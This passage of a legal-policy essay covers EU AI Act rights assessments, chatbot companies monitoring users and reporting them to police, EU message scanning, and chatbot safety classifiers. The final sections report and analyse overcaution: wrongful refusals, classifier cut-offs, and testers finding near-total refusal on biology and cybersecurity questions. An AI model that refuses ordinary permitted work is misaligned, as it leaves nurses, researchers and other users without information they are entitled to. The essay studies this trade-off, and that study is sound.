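Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of credit and insurance software (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). It does not cover an ordinary private employer, who must still tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and have competent staff oversee it, and who may need a data protection assessment.

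In a hypothetical case, a city government receives 10,000 job applications a year and uses software to choose 2,000 applicants for interview. The vendor trained the software on the city's past hiring decisions. Of the applicants, 1,000 are disabled. The city's assessment might look like this:

| Required content | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The software ranks applications and recruiters invite the top 2,000 |
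| Period and frequency | Every recruitment round for three years |
| People affected | All applicants, particularly disabled people, older people and parents returning to work |
| Specific risks of harm | The software may mark people down for gaps in their careers, which are more common among disabled applicants |
| Human oversight | A recruiter reviews a sample of the rejected applications |
| Response if harm occurs | Applicants can ask for a second look, and the city can suspend the software |

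The city must then send its results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not have to wait for approval. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, describes a five-phase method for public bodies.

The table is useful because it makes the city identify who might be harmed and decide what to do about it before anyone loses an interview. But the required content does not cover whether the city needs to rank applicants by software. If staff spent ten minutes on each application, they would need about 1,670 hours, or a year of full-time work for one employee. The city could also check applications against a short list of requirements and draw lots among those who meet them. A court applying the necessity step would want to know why neither option would work.

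The GDPR assessment does include the question of necessity. The Omnibus lets deployers insert parts of that assessment into the Article 27 assessment or refer to it there, so the Article 27 assessment could also cover necessity. EDRi worries that deployers will use this as a shortcut and consider only data protection. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* supports the cross-references but criticises data protection assessments for being unpublished and rarely covering all fundamental rights. The city could sensibly copy its analysis of necessity and write the part on disability discrimination from scratch.

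### How discrimination becomes a low risk score

Suppose the software selects 1,900 of the 9,000 applicants without disabilities (21%) for interviews and 100 of the 1,000 disabled applicants (10%). If the two groups are equally well qualified, selecting both at the same rate would have given 200 disabled people an interview, so 100 have lost one. The city has to assign a probability to this harm.

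| Denominator | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Disabled applicants | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Disabled applicants who should have had an interview | 100 / 200 | 50% |

On a scale with five equal bands, the first two figures are in the lowest band and the third is in the middle one. A city that wants a reassuring assessment can report 1% without saying anything false.

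Suppose the vendor then makes the software ignore career gaps, and the number of disabled people who wrongly lose an interview drops from 100 to 40. The city can report that it has reduced the risk by 60%, and it may well judge the remaining risk acceptable. This is an improvement, but it gives the 40 people who still wrongly lose an interview no reason to accept that outcome.

EU equality law starts with those 40 people. If a selection method puts disabled applicants at a particular disadvantage, the employer generally has to show that the method serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* stresses that once an applicant establishes a preliminary case of discrimination, the employer must prove that none took place. It finds no comparable help for complainants in the AI Act.

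Rejected applicants can still bring an equality claim under the AI Act's regime, and the Act could even help them, because they rarely know how the software treated everyone else and a good assessment would contain those figures. National equality bodies may request such documents, although the Omnibus requires them to go through the market surveillance authority. However, the city's lawyers, the authority and perhaps a judge may treat an "acceptable" score as an answer to the discrimination claim, even though nobody preparing the score had to consider whether the method was necessary.

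### The dispute over the tiers

Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi, who co-wrote Access Now's 2021 statement against risk-based rules, later examined the finished AI Act in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that the move away from the GDPR's rights-based approach undermines the Act's protection of human rights. The paper *The European Union's AI Act* similarly criticizes the Act for delegating critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress.

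The hiring example supports these objections. But within the EU, the AI Act applies alongside the GDPR and equality law, so people keep the rights those laws give them. Leufer and Hidvegi also expect other countries to copy the Act. The problem could be worse in a country that adopted the risk tiers without a law like the GDPR, because people there would lack those individual rights.

Ebers makes almost the opposite complaint, that the Act isn't truly risk-based. A regulator weighing risks should also count benefits, including what society loses when people don't use a helpful system, but the Act mostly deals with harm. Its risk categories are also fixed in advance and rest on little evidence. A harmless tool can be classed as high-risk because of the sector where people use it, and its provider then has to show that the tool deserves an exemption. Simple, predictable software can face the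 same duties as machine learning, while the Act doesn't cover military AI.

Gasiola and colleagues disagree about benefits, which they think the Act takes into account through a system's purpose. The two positions can be reconciled. The legislature considered benefits when it wrote the lists and exceptions, but a provider usually cannot escape a category by proving that its own product is very beneficial.

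If the Act counted benefits, the city in the hiring example would weigh 1,670 saved hours against 100 lost interviews, and the savings might outweigh the losses. Counting benefits would make the Act more consistent as risk regulation, but it would also make it easier to trade a minority's losses for a gain to everyone else. The proportionality test counts benefits too, but only after the city has shown that it could not get them in a less harmful way. Ebers's proposal would be safer for rights if it included that condition.

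Ebers also traces the Act's difficulty with rights to limits on the EU's legal powers. The EU has no general power to harmonise human rights law, so it based the Act mainly on its power over the internal market and wrote it largely as a product safety law.

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero considers Article 27 a political compromise, and its drafting history supports his view. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required deployers of high-risk systems in general to assess the effects on people's rights and consult those affected. The final text covers a bank that scores borrowers but not a supermarket chain that uses software to reject job applicants. Neither risk nor rights explains that difference very well, since being refused a job can be as serious as being refused a loan.

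### Two proposals for better assessments

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, want regulators and companies to assess concrete scenarios instead of broad categories. They borrow a framework from climate science that divides a risk into four parts:

- The hazard is the source of danger, such as a hiring model trained on biased decisions.
- Exposure means the people and values that the hazard could harm, such as disabled applicants and equal treatment.
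- Vulnerability is whatever makes the harm more likely or worse, such as applicants who cannot afford a lawyer.
- The response consists of existing protections, such as a recruiter's review.

The parts of a risk can interact. A biased ranking of job applicants does more damage when recruiters trust it without checking, so a company that scored the two problems separately would underestimate the harm. Assessing these parts together is a clear improvement on estimating a single probability.

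Their next step is more doubtful. To decide whether a scenario belongs in a given tier, Novelli and colleagues use a version of Alexy's weight formula:

W = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

I measures how much the tier's restrictions interfere with the good the system is meant to do. They score it 16 for a ban, 4 for high-risk duties, 2 for limited duties and 1 for none. C is the importance of protecting the right the system endangers, and W₁ and W₂ are abstract weights. They accept any result from 1 to 4. The upper limit reflects a principle in British safety law that companies must reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate.

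They test this on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The software serves public safety but endangers the principle that courts punish people only for their own guilt. They give both principles an abstract weight of 4 and C a value of 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4 for a ban and (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1 for high-risk duties, and both are within the range they accept. Banning the software and allowing it under conditions therefore both pass, so the formula does not help with the choice it was meant to inform.

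For simplicity, Novelli and colleagues also leave out Alexy's variable for the reliability of the evidence. With it included, the ban would score 8 and fail if the danger to defendants were only plausible (1/2). Some of their sample calculations also use a value of 8, which is not on their scale. They say nobody can set binding numbers in advance. They also concede that detailed scenarios could deter investment at first, but the scenarios are worth keeping without the formula.

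Gasiola and colleagues propose a different solution. They put severity before probability, so the city could not use the 1% figure at the start to dismiss a serious harm, such as losing a job opportunity because of a disability. They also want companies to report probabilities under several interpretations, so the city would have to disclose the 1%, the 10% and the 50%. This would also deal with companies that collect no data on harm and then treat its probability as zero.

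Their method then weighs the expected harm against the system's purpose, and the harm that regulation would prevent against its costs to companies and regulators. It selects the lowest risk tier that keeps the result acceptable. This resembles the necessity step, but the method selects the rule that burdens the provider least, whereas a court looks for the measure that intrudes least on the person. Under this method, the city could choose the lightest adequate safeguards for its software without comparing the software with having people read the applications.

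To prevent what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", someone other than the company has to choose how to measure the risk. The European Commission's AI Office could do this through the questionnaire for rights assessments, which Article 27 requires it to write. It could ask deployers for error rates by group and for the alternatives they considered. But the Omnibus describes the questionnaire as a way to simplify compliance, so a longer form would be hard to justify.

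## Monitoring chatbot users and reporting them to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from British Columbia. She had played out violent scenarios with the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of an attack. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

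O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The software had found the account and people had read the chats, so the decision depended on OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police. O'Leary also disclosed that the user had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the user's name became public.

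### Where OpenAI set the threshold

OpenAI's newer criteria allow staff to refer a user to the police if violence may be imminent, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that staff would refer the banned account if they found it today. She wrote that OpenAI had worked on these criteria with outside experts over the "several months" before her letter, so the work may have begun before the shooting. If it did, applying the new criteria to accounts already banned might have identified this one before the shooting. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, as Laura Osman reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026).

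Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense for the police, who can keep watching a suspect until the danger becomes clearer. It works less well for a company that bans the user, because the ban ends the conversation that might have provided clearer evidence. OpenAI's staff decided that no attack was imminent and closed the account, so they were unlikely to reassess the threat.

One case can't show that the old threshold was too high. Everyone now knows which banned user went on to kill, but in June 2025 the reviewers had to distinguish her from everyone else who wrote similar things. A company that cared only about total harm would compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone, B the harm that a referral would then prevent, and C the harm of reporting someone who is no danger. A referral lowers expected harm if:

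p × B > (1 − p) × C

If B is 1,000 times C, the company should report anyone whose chance of attacking exceeds about 0.1%. About 1,000 of every 1,001 people it reported at that threshold would be harmless. If the police could stop only one attack in ten, B would fall to 100 times C and the threshold would rise to about 1%.

"Credible and imminent" is a different kind of threshold because it requires evidence about the particular user's plans, much as the German court's "identifiable danger" does, and a larger number of potential victims doesn't lower it. OpenAI's newer criteria keep both words but can be met with less evidence, which moves them closer to the calculation.

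OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to charges (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Governments asked for the content of users' data 146 times in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, so the company may now volunteer such information more often than governments request it.

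In one such case that Rijo describes, OpenAI gave the FBI information about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer, and the FBI passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

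An identified child was apparently in danger, so police would be expected to act on this sort of information under *Osman v. United Kingdom*. But if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the police could not tell whether the man was making plans or taking part in a story that the chatbot had helped to develop. A company that reports a user should hand over both sides of the relevant exchange.

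Other companies face the same choice. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so.

### What Canada's bill requires

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), in June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social networks and chatbots, but it would not require chatbot companies to report anyone to the police.

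It would require the company to have its chatbot interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would then have to direct her to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets her interact with a person.

The bill also says that companies need not "proactively search" for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt everyone who states a violent intention unless software checks every message for one. Such checking is less of a change for a chatbot company than it would be for a telephone company, because a chatbot already has to process each message to answer it. The more serious interference begins when the company stores a warning next to someone's name or shows their conversation to an employee.

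The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This standard is far broader than "credible and imminent", since suspecting a risk is enough and the attack could be years away. The Commission could narrow it. The Commission would also have to consider privacy and freedom of expression, and consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner.

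Each company would also submit a digital safety plan and publish a version of it.

| Information about police notifications | The Commission receives it | The public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's criteria and procedures, if it has any | Yes | Yes, except confidential business information |
| Number of notifications and names of the police forces | Yes | Yes, unless this could harm an investigation |
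| Circumstances of the notifications | Yes | No |

The words "if any" leave a gap, because a company without criteria could simply say that it had none. The bill also protects chatbot users less than users of social media. It exempts private messages between people on social networks, but not private conversations with a chatbot. Under the bill, the main duty to reduce harmful content on social networks doesn't require disproportionate limits on expression, but no clause restricts the chatbot duties in the same way.

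The government would have to review the law within three years and every five years after that, and recommend each time whether to make reporting compulsory. Collecting evidence before imposing the more intrusive duty is a good idea. But the review only has to analyse how well companies' measures ensure that dangerous content reaches the police, not how many harmless people the companies report. Without that figure, the case for compulsory reporting will look stronger than it is.

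On 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left. MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year and says the government's majority will let it decide which ones succeed (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

Much of the debate has been about the bill's proposed ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the government has left dozens of key issues to future regulations. The chatbot rules have the same weakness, because the Commission could order further measures when a user states a violent intention, and someone might argue that these include reporting the user to the police. The planned review suggests that the drafters wanted Parliament to decide whether to require such reports.

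### Whether reporting should be compulsory

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge attack. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Whether a call could have done so depends on what the police could lawfully have done with the information eight months before the attack. Outsiders can't judge this without the chats, which the province says OpenAI has refused to hand over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's attorney general has also asked for a Criminal Code change to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

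The best argument for a legal duty is that private companies shouldn't decide how much danger to other people is tolerable. A company has commercial reasons to keep its users' trust, and the people at risk have no say in its rules. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, observes that restricting access to chatbots doesn't settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. According to The Logic, Justice Minister Sean Fraser told reporters there were problems in how OpenAI assessed the credibility and imminence of threats. His criticism supports a common standard, but not necessarily a duty backed by fines.

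Michael Geist, a law professor at the same university, wants companies to be more open about their practices instead, as the title of Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) indicates. Publishing counts and criteria would show whether companies treat similar threats alike, without sending more names to the police. But it would not help the victims of a company that publishes a bad threshold and follows it.

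Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, calls Canada's federal AI bill an important first step whose effect will depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026).

Fines make over-reporting likely, because a company pays for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one. MediaPolicy.ca describes a similar worry among free speech advocates, who expect the bill's fines to make social networks too quick to remove posts. If staff reviewed every flag from the hypothetical scanner, they would be reviewing 800 people planning violence and about 100,000 harmless users.

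| Reviewers | Planners reported | Harmless people reported | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: report 90% of the planners and 5% of the others | 720 | 5,000 | 12.6% |
| Afraid of a fine: report 95% and 20% | 760 | 20,000 | 3.7% |

Fear of a fine leads the company to report 40 more planners and 15,000 more harmless people, or 375 harmless people for each extra planner. Since only one planner in 100 would have killed someone, the company reports 37,500 more harmless people for each additional death averted. The police also have to find 760 planners among almost 21,000 reports, instead of 720 among fewer than 6,000, so they may give some of the extra planners less attention than the original 720 would have had.

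Compulsory reporting works better where the content is itself illegal. A photograph of child sexual abuse is nearly always illegal whoever sends it, whereas a violent paragraph may be a threat, part of a novel or a description of a nightmare. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, between January and June 2026.

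Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The service does not have to search for such information. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar question in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). It allowed a psychiatrist consulted by a defence lawyer to disclose what the accused had told him about plans to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, even though legal privilege covered the conversation. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence. Privilege is one of the strongest protections of confidentiality in Canadian law, so chatbot users can't reasonably claim a higher threshold for disclosure, though they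 can object to one as low as suspicion of a risk.

### Europe's permission to scan private messages

The European Union has argued about scanning for much longer, though over child sexual abuse rather than violence. In December 2020, its rules on the confidentiality of communications began to cover messaging services, which made it unclear whether the voluntary scanning some companies already did was legal. In 2021, the EU adopted a temporary exception that allowed but did not require companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, meaning attempts by adults to win a child's trust to abuse the child. The exception was due to expire in August 2024, but the EU extended it to April 2026.

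The exception covered methods that differ greatly in how intrusive they are. Software finds known images by comparing each picture with a list of digital fingerprints, which reveals almost nothing about pictures that don't match. To find new images or grooming, it has to estimate what a picture shows or what a conversation means, so it examines lawful messages much more closely and makes more mistakes.

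The European Commission conceded in its 2023 report on the law that the available data were not enough to determine definitively whether it was proportionate. National police figures are more useful. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,000 reports through NCMEC in 2024, which covered public posts as well as private messages. It considered only about half of them relevant under German criminal law. That share is far higher than the hypothetical scanner's 0.8%, but it still means around 100,000 reports in one year were about content that was not criminal.

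In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected a further extension. The permission lapsed in April, and the EU renewed it in July. The gap may provide evidence about whether scanning is necessary. If some services stopped scanning and the police then lost many of the kind of leads that had helped them rescue children, this would be good evidence that scanning works. If the police found as many victims by other means, the case for necessity would be much weaker. A fall in the number of reports would show little, because reports would be expected to fall when scanning stops.

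Parliament and the member states are still negotiating a permanent law. In 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan, including on services with end-to-end encryption. In 2023 Parliament proposed requiring a court to approve each order, limiting orders to people or groups under suspicion, and exempting encrypted services. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning and proposed making the permission for voluntary scanning permanent.

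Parliament's version is similar to the narrower scan of reported users in the earlier example, and is the easiest to defend at the necessity step. Under the member states' version, users of a service that scans face the same interference as under the Commission's, although the member states' version seems milder because no service has to scan. The company, rather than a judge, also decides who is scanned. Permission to scan can also be harder to challenge than an order to do so.

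The confidentiality rules protect messages between people, so they probably don't cover a conversation with a chatbot. In the EU, a chatbot company that examines its users' conversations mainly has to satisfy the GDPR.

### Five measures, from mild to intrusive

The possible measures can be roughly ranked. If a statute required each of them, the government would have to justify each one, and they would be open to challenge at different steps of the proportionality test.

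| Measure | What happens to the user | Step most open to challenge | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | She learns what could lead to a referral | Suitability | Whether dangerous users change what they write |
| Interrupt and refer | The chatbot breaks off and offers human help | Suitability | How many people reach help, compared with a chatbot that goes on talking |
| Human review | An employee reads her conversation | Necessity | How accurate reviewers are when they see more or less of it |
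| Mandatory reporting | The police learn her name | Necessity | What police find after voluntary and compulsory reports |
| Scanning of everything | Software searches all conversations for suspects | Balancing | How many more attacks it prevents than a narrower search |

Publishing the criteria for reporting users hardly interferes with anyone's rights, so if it helps at all, little else is needed to justify it. The usual objection is that people planning violence will learn what to avoid. That is a reason to keep keyword lists and software settings secret, but not a good reason to hide the reporting threshold itself. The words "credible and imminent" give a planner very little help, and they tell ordinary users roughly what a company may do with their conversations, which they would otherwise have to guess.

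Interrupting a conversation keeps it away from the police, but it may not help the user. Someone whose chatbot stops in the middle of a crisis might call the service it suggests, or might open another chatbot that doesn't interrupt. Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to go further and let ChatGPT end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. A milder alternative is to offer the crisis service and continue the conversation in a calming way. A randomised trial could compare the two, at least for users who are not in immediate danger. It should measure outcomes for suicidal and violent users separately, since a response that works for one group may fail for the other.

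For human review, the necessity step is about how much an employee needs to read. OpenAI writes about its own systems that warning signs can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A reviewer who sees only one alarming sentence will make many mistakes, but one who reads six months of chats will learn about the user's health, marriage and work. The company could show reviewers a short excerpt without a name, and give them more only if the excerpt justified it. To find out how much less accurate this would make their decisions, it could test reviewers on a mix of invented cases and old ones whose outcome it knows.

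The number of reviewers also matters. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. If nobody reads a flagged message in time, the review intrudes on the user without protecting anyone. A court should ask for both the error rate and the delay between flag and decision.

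To defend mandatory reporting, a government would have to show that it would catch dangerous people whom voluntary reporting under published criteria misses. The number of referrals can't show this. OpenAI's 200 referrals would be a success if most concerned real plans, and a serious problem if nearly all concerned fiction. To find out, the companies or the regulator would need the police to tell them what they found, which Bill C-34 does not require. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing any particular figures.

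The outcome would also depend on how the legislature words the duty. A duty to report a specific and serious threat to an identifiable person would probably survive, because it resembles the standard in *Smith v. Jones* and would lead to few reports about harmless people. A broader duty to report every reasonable suspicion of a risk would probably fail, because the narrower one would achieve most of the benefit.

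A duty to scan everything, at the top of the ladder, is less distinct from the other measures than the table suggests. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge account because its software was already checking conversations automatically, and without some automatic check its staff would have had little to review or report. The duty would go further if it made companies search all conversations, including old ones, for suspects and keep the results. Such a search would be a severe interference under the German court's factors, and a general search could not meet that court's requirement of an identifiable danger.

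Better data could still narrow the disagreement about scanning. If a search of flagged accounts found nearly all the planners, the full scan would be hard to defend. If the full scan found many more, a judge would have to weigh those extra cases against everyone's privacy, and error rates can't determine how much weight each deserves.

### When people stop asking for help

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone they know. A new mother may write that she has unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby, and a man may describe his anger at a former colleague because he wants it to pass. If they expect a visit from the police, some will say nothing. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it affects both sides of the balancing step. The mother loses a place to speak in confidence, which adds to the interference with her rights. Her baby may also be in more danger if nobody directs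 her to help, which reduces the safety gain.

A reporting scheme can lose as many lives as it saves if it deters people from confiding in chatbots. Suppose that one million users a year confide suicidal or violent thoughts, and that steering them towards help saves one life for every 10,000 users, or 100 in total. Suppose also that the scheme averts eight deaths, as the hypothetical scanner does. If 8% of these users stop confiding, eight of the 100 lives are lost and the scheme saves nobody on balance. If 2% stop, it still saves six. These numbers are invented, but a government can't claim a safety gain until it has some idea of how many people will stop confiding.

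The closest evidence concerns therapists. After a California court ruled in *Tarasoff* (1976) that therapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, many US states adopted duties to warn, at different times and in different forms. The economist Griffin Edwards compared the states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided violent patients. This is a single study and homicide rates have many causes, so the estimate could easily be wrong, but it makes it harder to assume that more reporting means less violence.

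Chatbot users may react differently. Someone who loses trust in a chatbot might talk to a doctor or a friend instead, which could be better for her. Others might confide more readily if they believed the company would get help in an emergency. Interrupting conversations could also discourage people from confiding, particularly if they learn that any mention of suicide ends the discussion.

Bill C-34 would offer a good opportunity to find out whether the interruption duty makes users less willing to mention suicidal or violent thoughts. If the bill becomes law, the duty will begin for users in Canada on a fixed date, while users in most other countries will keep the old system. Companies could count how many people in each country mention such thoughts before and after that date, and how many of them go on to contact a crisis service, without publishing anything about an individual. If disclosures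 fell only in Canada, the government would know, before deciding whether to make companies report users, that some people had stopped mentioning these thoughts.

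## Screening what AI systems say

Instead of reporting a dangerous user, a company can stop its chatbot from answering. This keeps the user's name away from the police, but it limits what people can find out, and freedom of expression covers receiving information as well as giving it.

Developers mainly screen answers by training the model to decline dangerous requests and by adding classifiers, separate programs that score requests or answers for danger and block those that score too high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes using both, along with later searches for misuse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. According to *Behold Mythos!*, when a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 either refuses it or hands it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user about the switch.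 Canada's Bill C-34 would require a related kind of screening, in which chatbots interrupt users who state a violent intention.

### Missed harms and wrongful refusals

A nurse and a poisoner can ask a chatbot the same question about the lethal dose of a heart drug. Answering puts anyone a poisoner might target at risk of being killed, and refusing denies the nurse information she needs for her work. A classifier can score how dangerous a question is, but it cannot detect the intent behind it, so the company has to choose a cut-off score above which the chatbot refuses.

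In an invented example, a chatbot receives one million questions a year about poisons and overdoses, and 1,000 of them come from people who mean to harm someone.

| Refuse above a score of | Dangerous questions answered | Harmless questions refused | Share of harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 70 | 150 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 60,000 | 6% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 stops 250 more dangerous answers and causes 9,000 more wrongful refusals, or 36 for each dangerous answer stopped. Lowering it from 70 to 50 stops another 100 and causes 50,000 more wrongful refusals, or 500 for each dangerous answer stopped.

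Suppose that one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened. The second change then averts 0.1 deaths a year, or one death for every 500,000 wrongful refusals. But a wrongful refusal can also lead to a death, for example when a father asks how many tablets are dangerous because his daughter has just swallowed some. If one wrongful refusal in 500,000 fatally delays treatment, the lower cut-off saves no lives on balance. So even a regulator who cares only about reducing total risk has to count both errors.

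A better classifier can reduce both errors, whereas moving the cut-off only reduces one by increasing the other. It can be hard to tell which has happened. Anthropic states in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones. The increase in both kinds of refusal looks at least partly like the result of a lower cut-off.

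### What the published refusal rates leave out

OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* defines a separate score for each error: how often the model avoids unsafe output, and how often it complies with a harmless request. Either score means little alone. For example, a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests.

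In the summaries of its 2026 system cards, Anthropic describes the rates of wrongful refusals in words. In June it called them "very low" for Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, and in July it placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. These descriptions concern tests on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, not Fable 5's classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of questions on those two subjects. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that it handed about 8% of the tasks in a broad set to a less capable model, and most of those tasks were science questions.

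A refusal rate can therefore be very low for most people and close to 100% for a few. If 2% of users are biologists who are refused half the time, and everyone else is refused once in 1,000 requests, the overall rate is about 1.1%. That average obscures how often the biologists are refused, though they have the strongest complaint, much as the scanner's overall error rate obscured its effect on horror writers.

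Users may also face different cut-offs. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and extend that caution to more subjects that have both harmless and harmful uses. Reacting to evidence about a particular user is easier to justify than refusing everyone. But toxicologists and security researchers often ask alarming questions for work, so they may be more likely to be flagged and then refused more often. A company should publish how many flagged users turn out to be harmless.

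Outsiders can measure some of this with few resources. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects and counted the refusals, using Opus 4.8 for comparison. The tester warns that a company can adjust a classifier without changing the model. A figure from launch day may therefore be wrong a month later. In September, for instance, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, although the company had chosen a wider safety margin and expected to keep blocking some harmless uses.

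In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends the classifiers' caution. He estimates that users lose access to Fable about 5% of the time, and argues that they would realistically otherwise be using the weaker model all the time, because Anthropic would not release Fable without the classifiers. This is a reasonable defence of the whole arrangement, but it gives weaker support to any particular cut-off, because Anthropic could also have released the model with a slightly higher one.

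### Europe's conditions for copyright filters

The closest European precedent concerns copyright. Article 17 of a 2019 EU directive made sites such as YouTube liable when users upload films or music without permission. A site avoids liability if it makes its best efforts to get a licence, block works that copyright holders have identified, and remove infringing copies and keep them from returning. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the duties to block uploads in advance. Poland argued that companies afraid of liability would install crude filters that also blocked lawful material.

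In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed with part of this argument. The directive never mentions filters, but a large site can't check every upload by hand. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, the court therefore treated the directive as requiring automatic filtering in practice, and found that this interferes with users' freedom of expression.

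The court nonetheless upheld Article 17. The interference had a basis in law and protected other people's property. It left the essence of free expression intact because the directive forbids sites from blocking lawful uploads. At the necessity step, the court considered a milder system in which sites would remove material only after a complaint. The court rejected this alternative because it would protect copyright less effectively, applying the strict reading of "equally effective" that makes the necessity step so weak.

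The safeguards decided the rest:

- A filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. One that might fail to do so would be incompatible with freedom of expression.
- Users must be able to upload quotations, parody and pastiche, and sites must tell them so.
- A site has to block a work only after the copyright holder has supplied the necessary information about it.
- The law may not make a site block material if the site would have to assess for itself whether it is lawful.
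- Users must have a quick complaints procedure with human review, and access to a court.

Computer Law Review International's *Court of Justice of the EU* (2022) presents the first condition as part of a fair balance between expression and intellectual property. Verfassungsblog's *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022) says in its subtitle that the court "saved" Article 17. But the court did not say how many errors a filter may make, and critics found the same gap in the ruling on air passengers that it issued two months later.

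Germany had already tried to make the standard workable. Its 2021 law generally requires a site to leave an upload online while the site handles a complaint if the upload combines less than half of someone else's work with other material and uses at most 15 seconds of film or sound, or 160 characters of text. Sites following such a rule will remove some piracy too late, but software can apply the rule reliably.

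### Whether a chatbot's refusal could meet them

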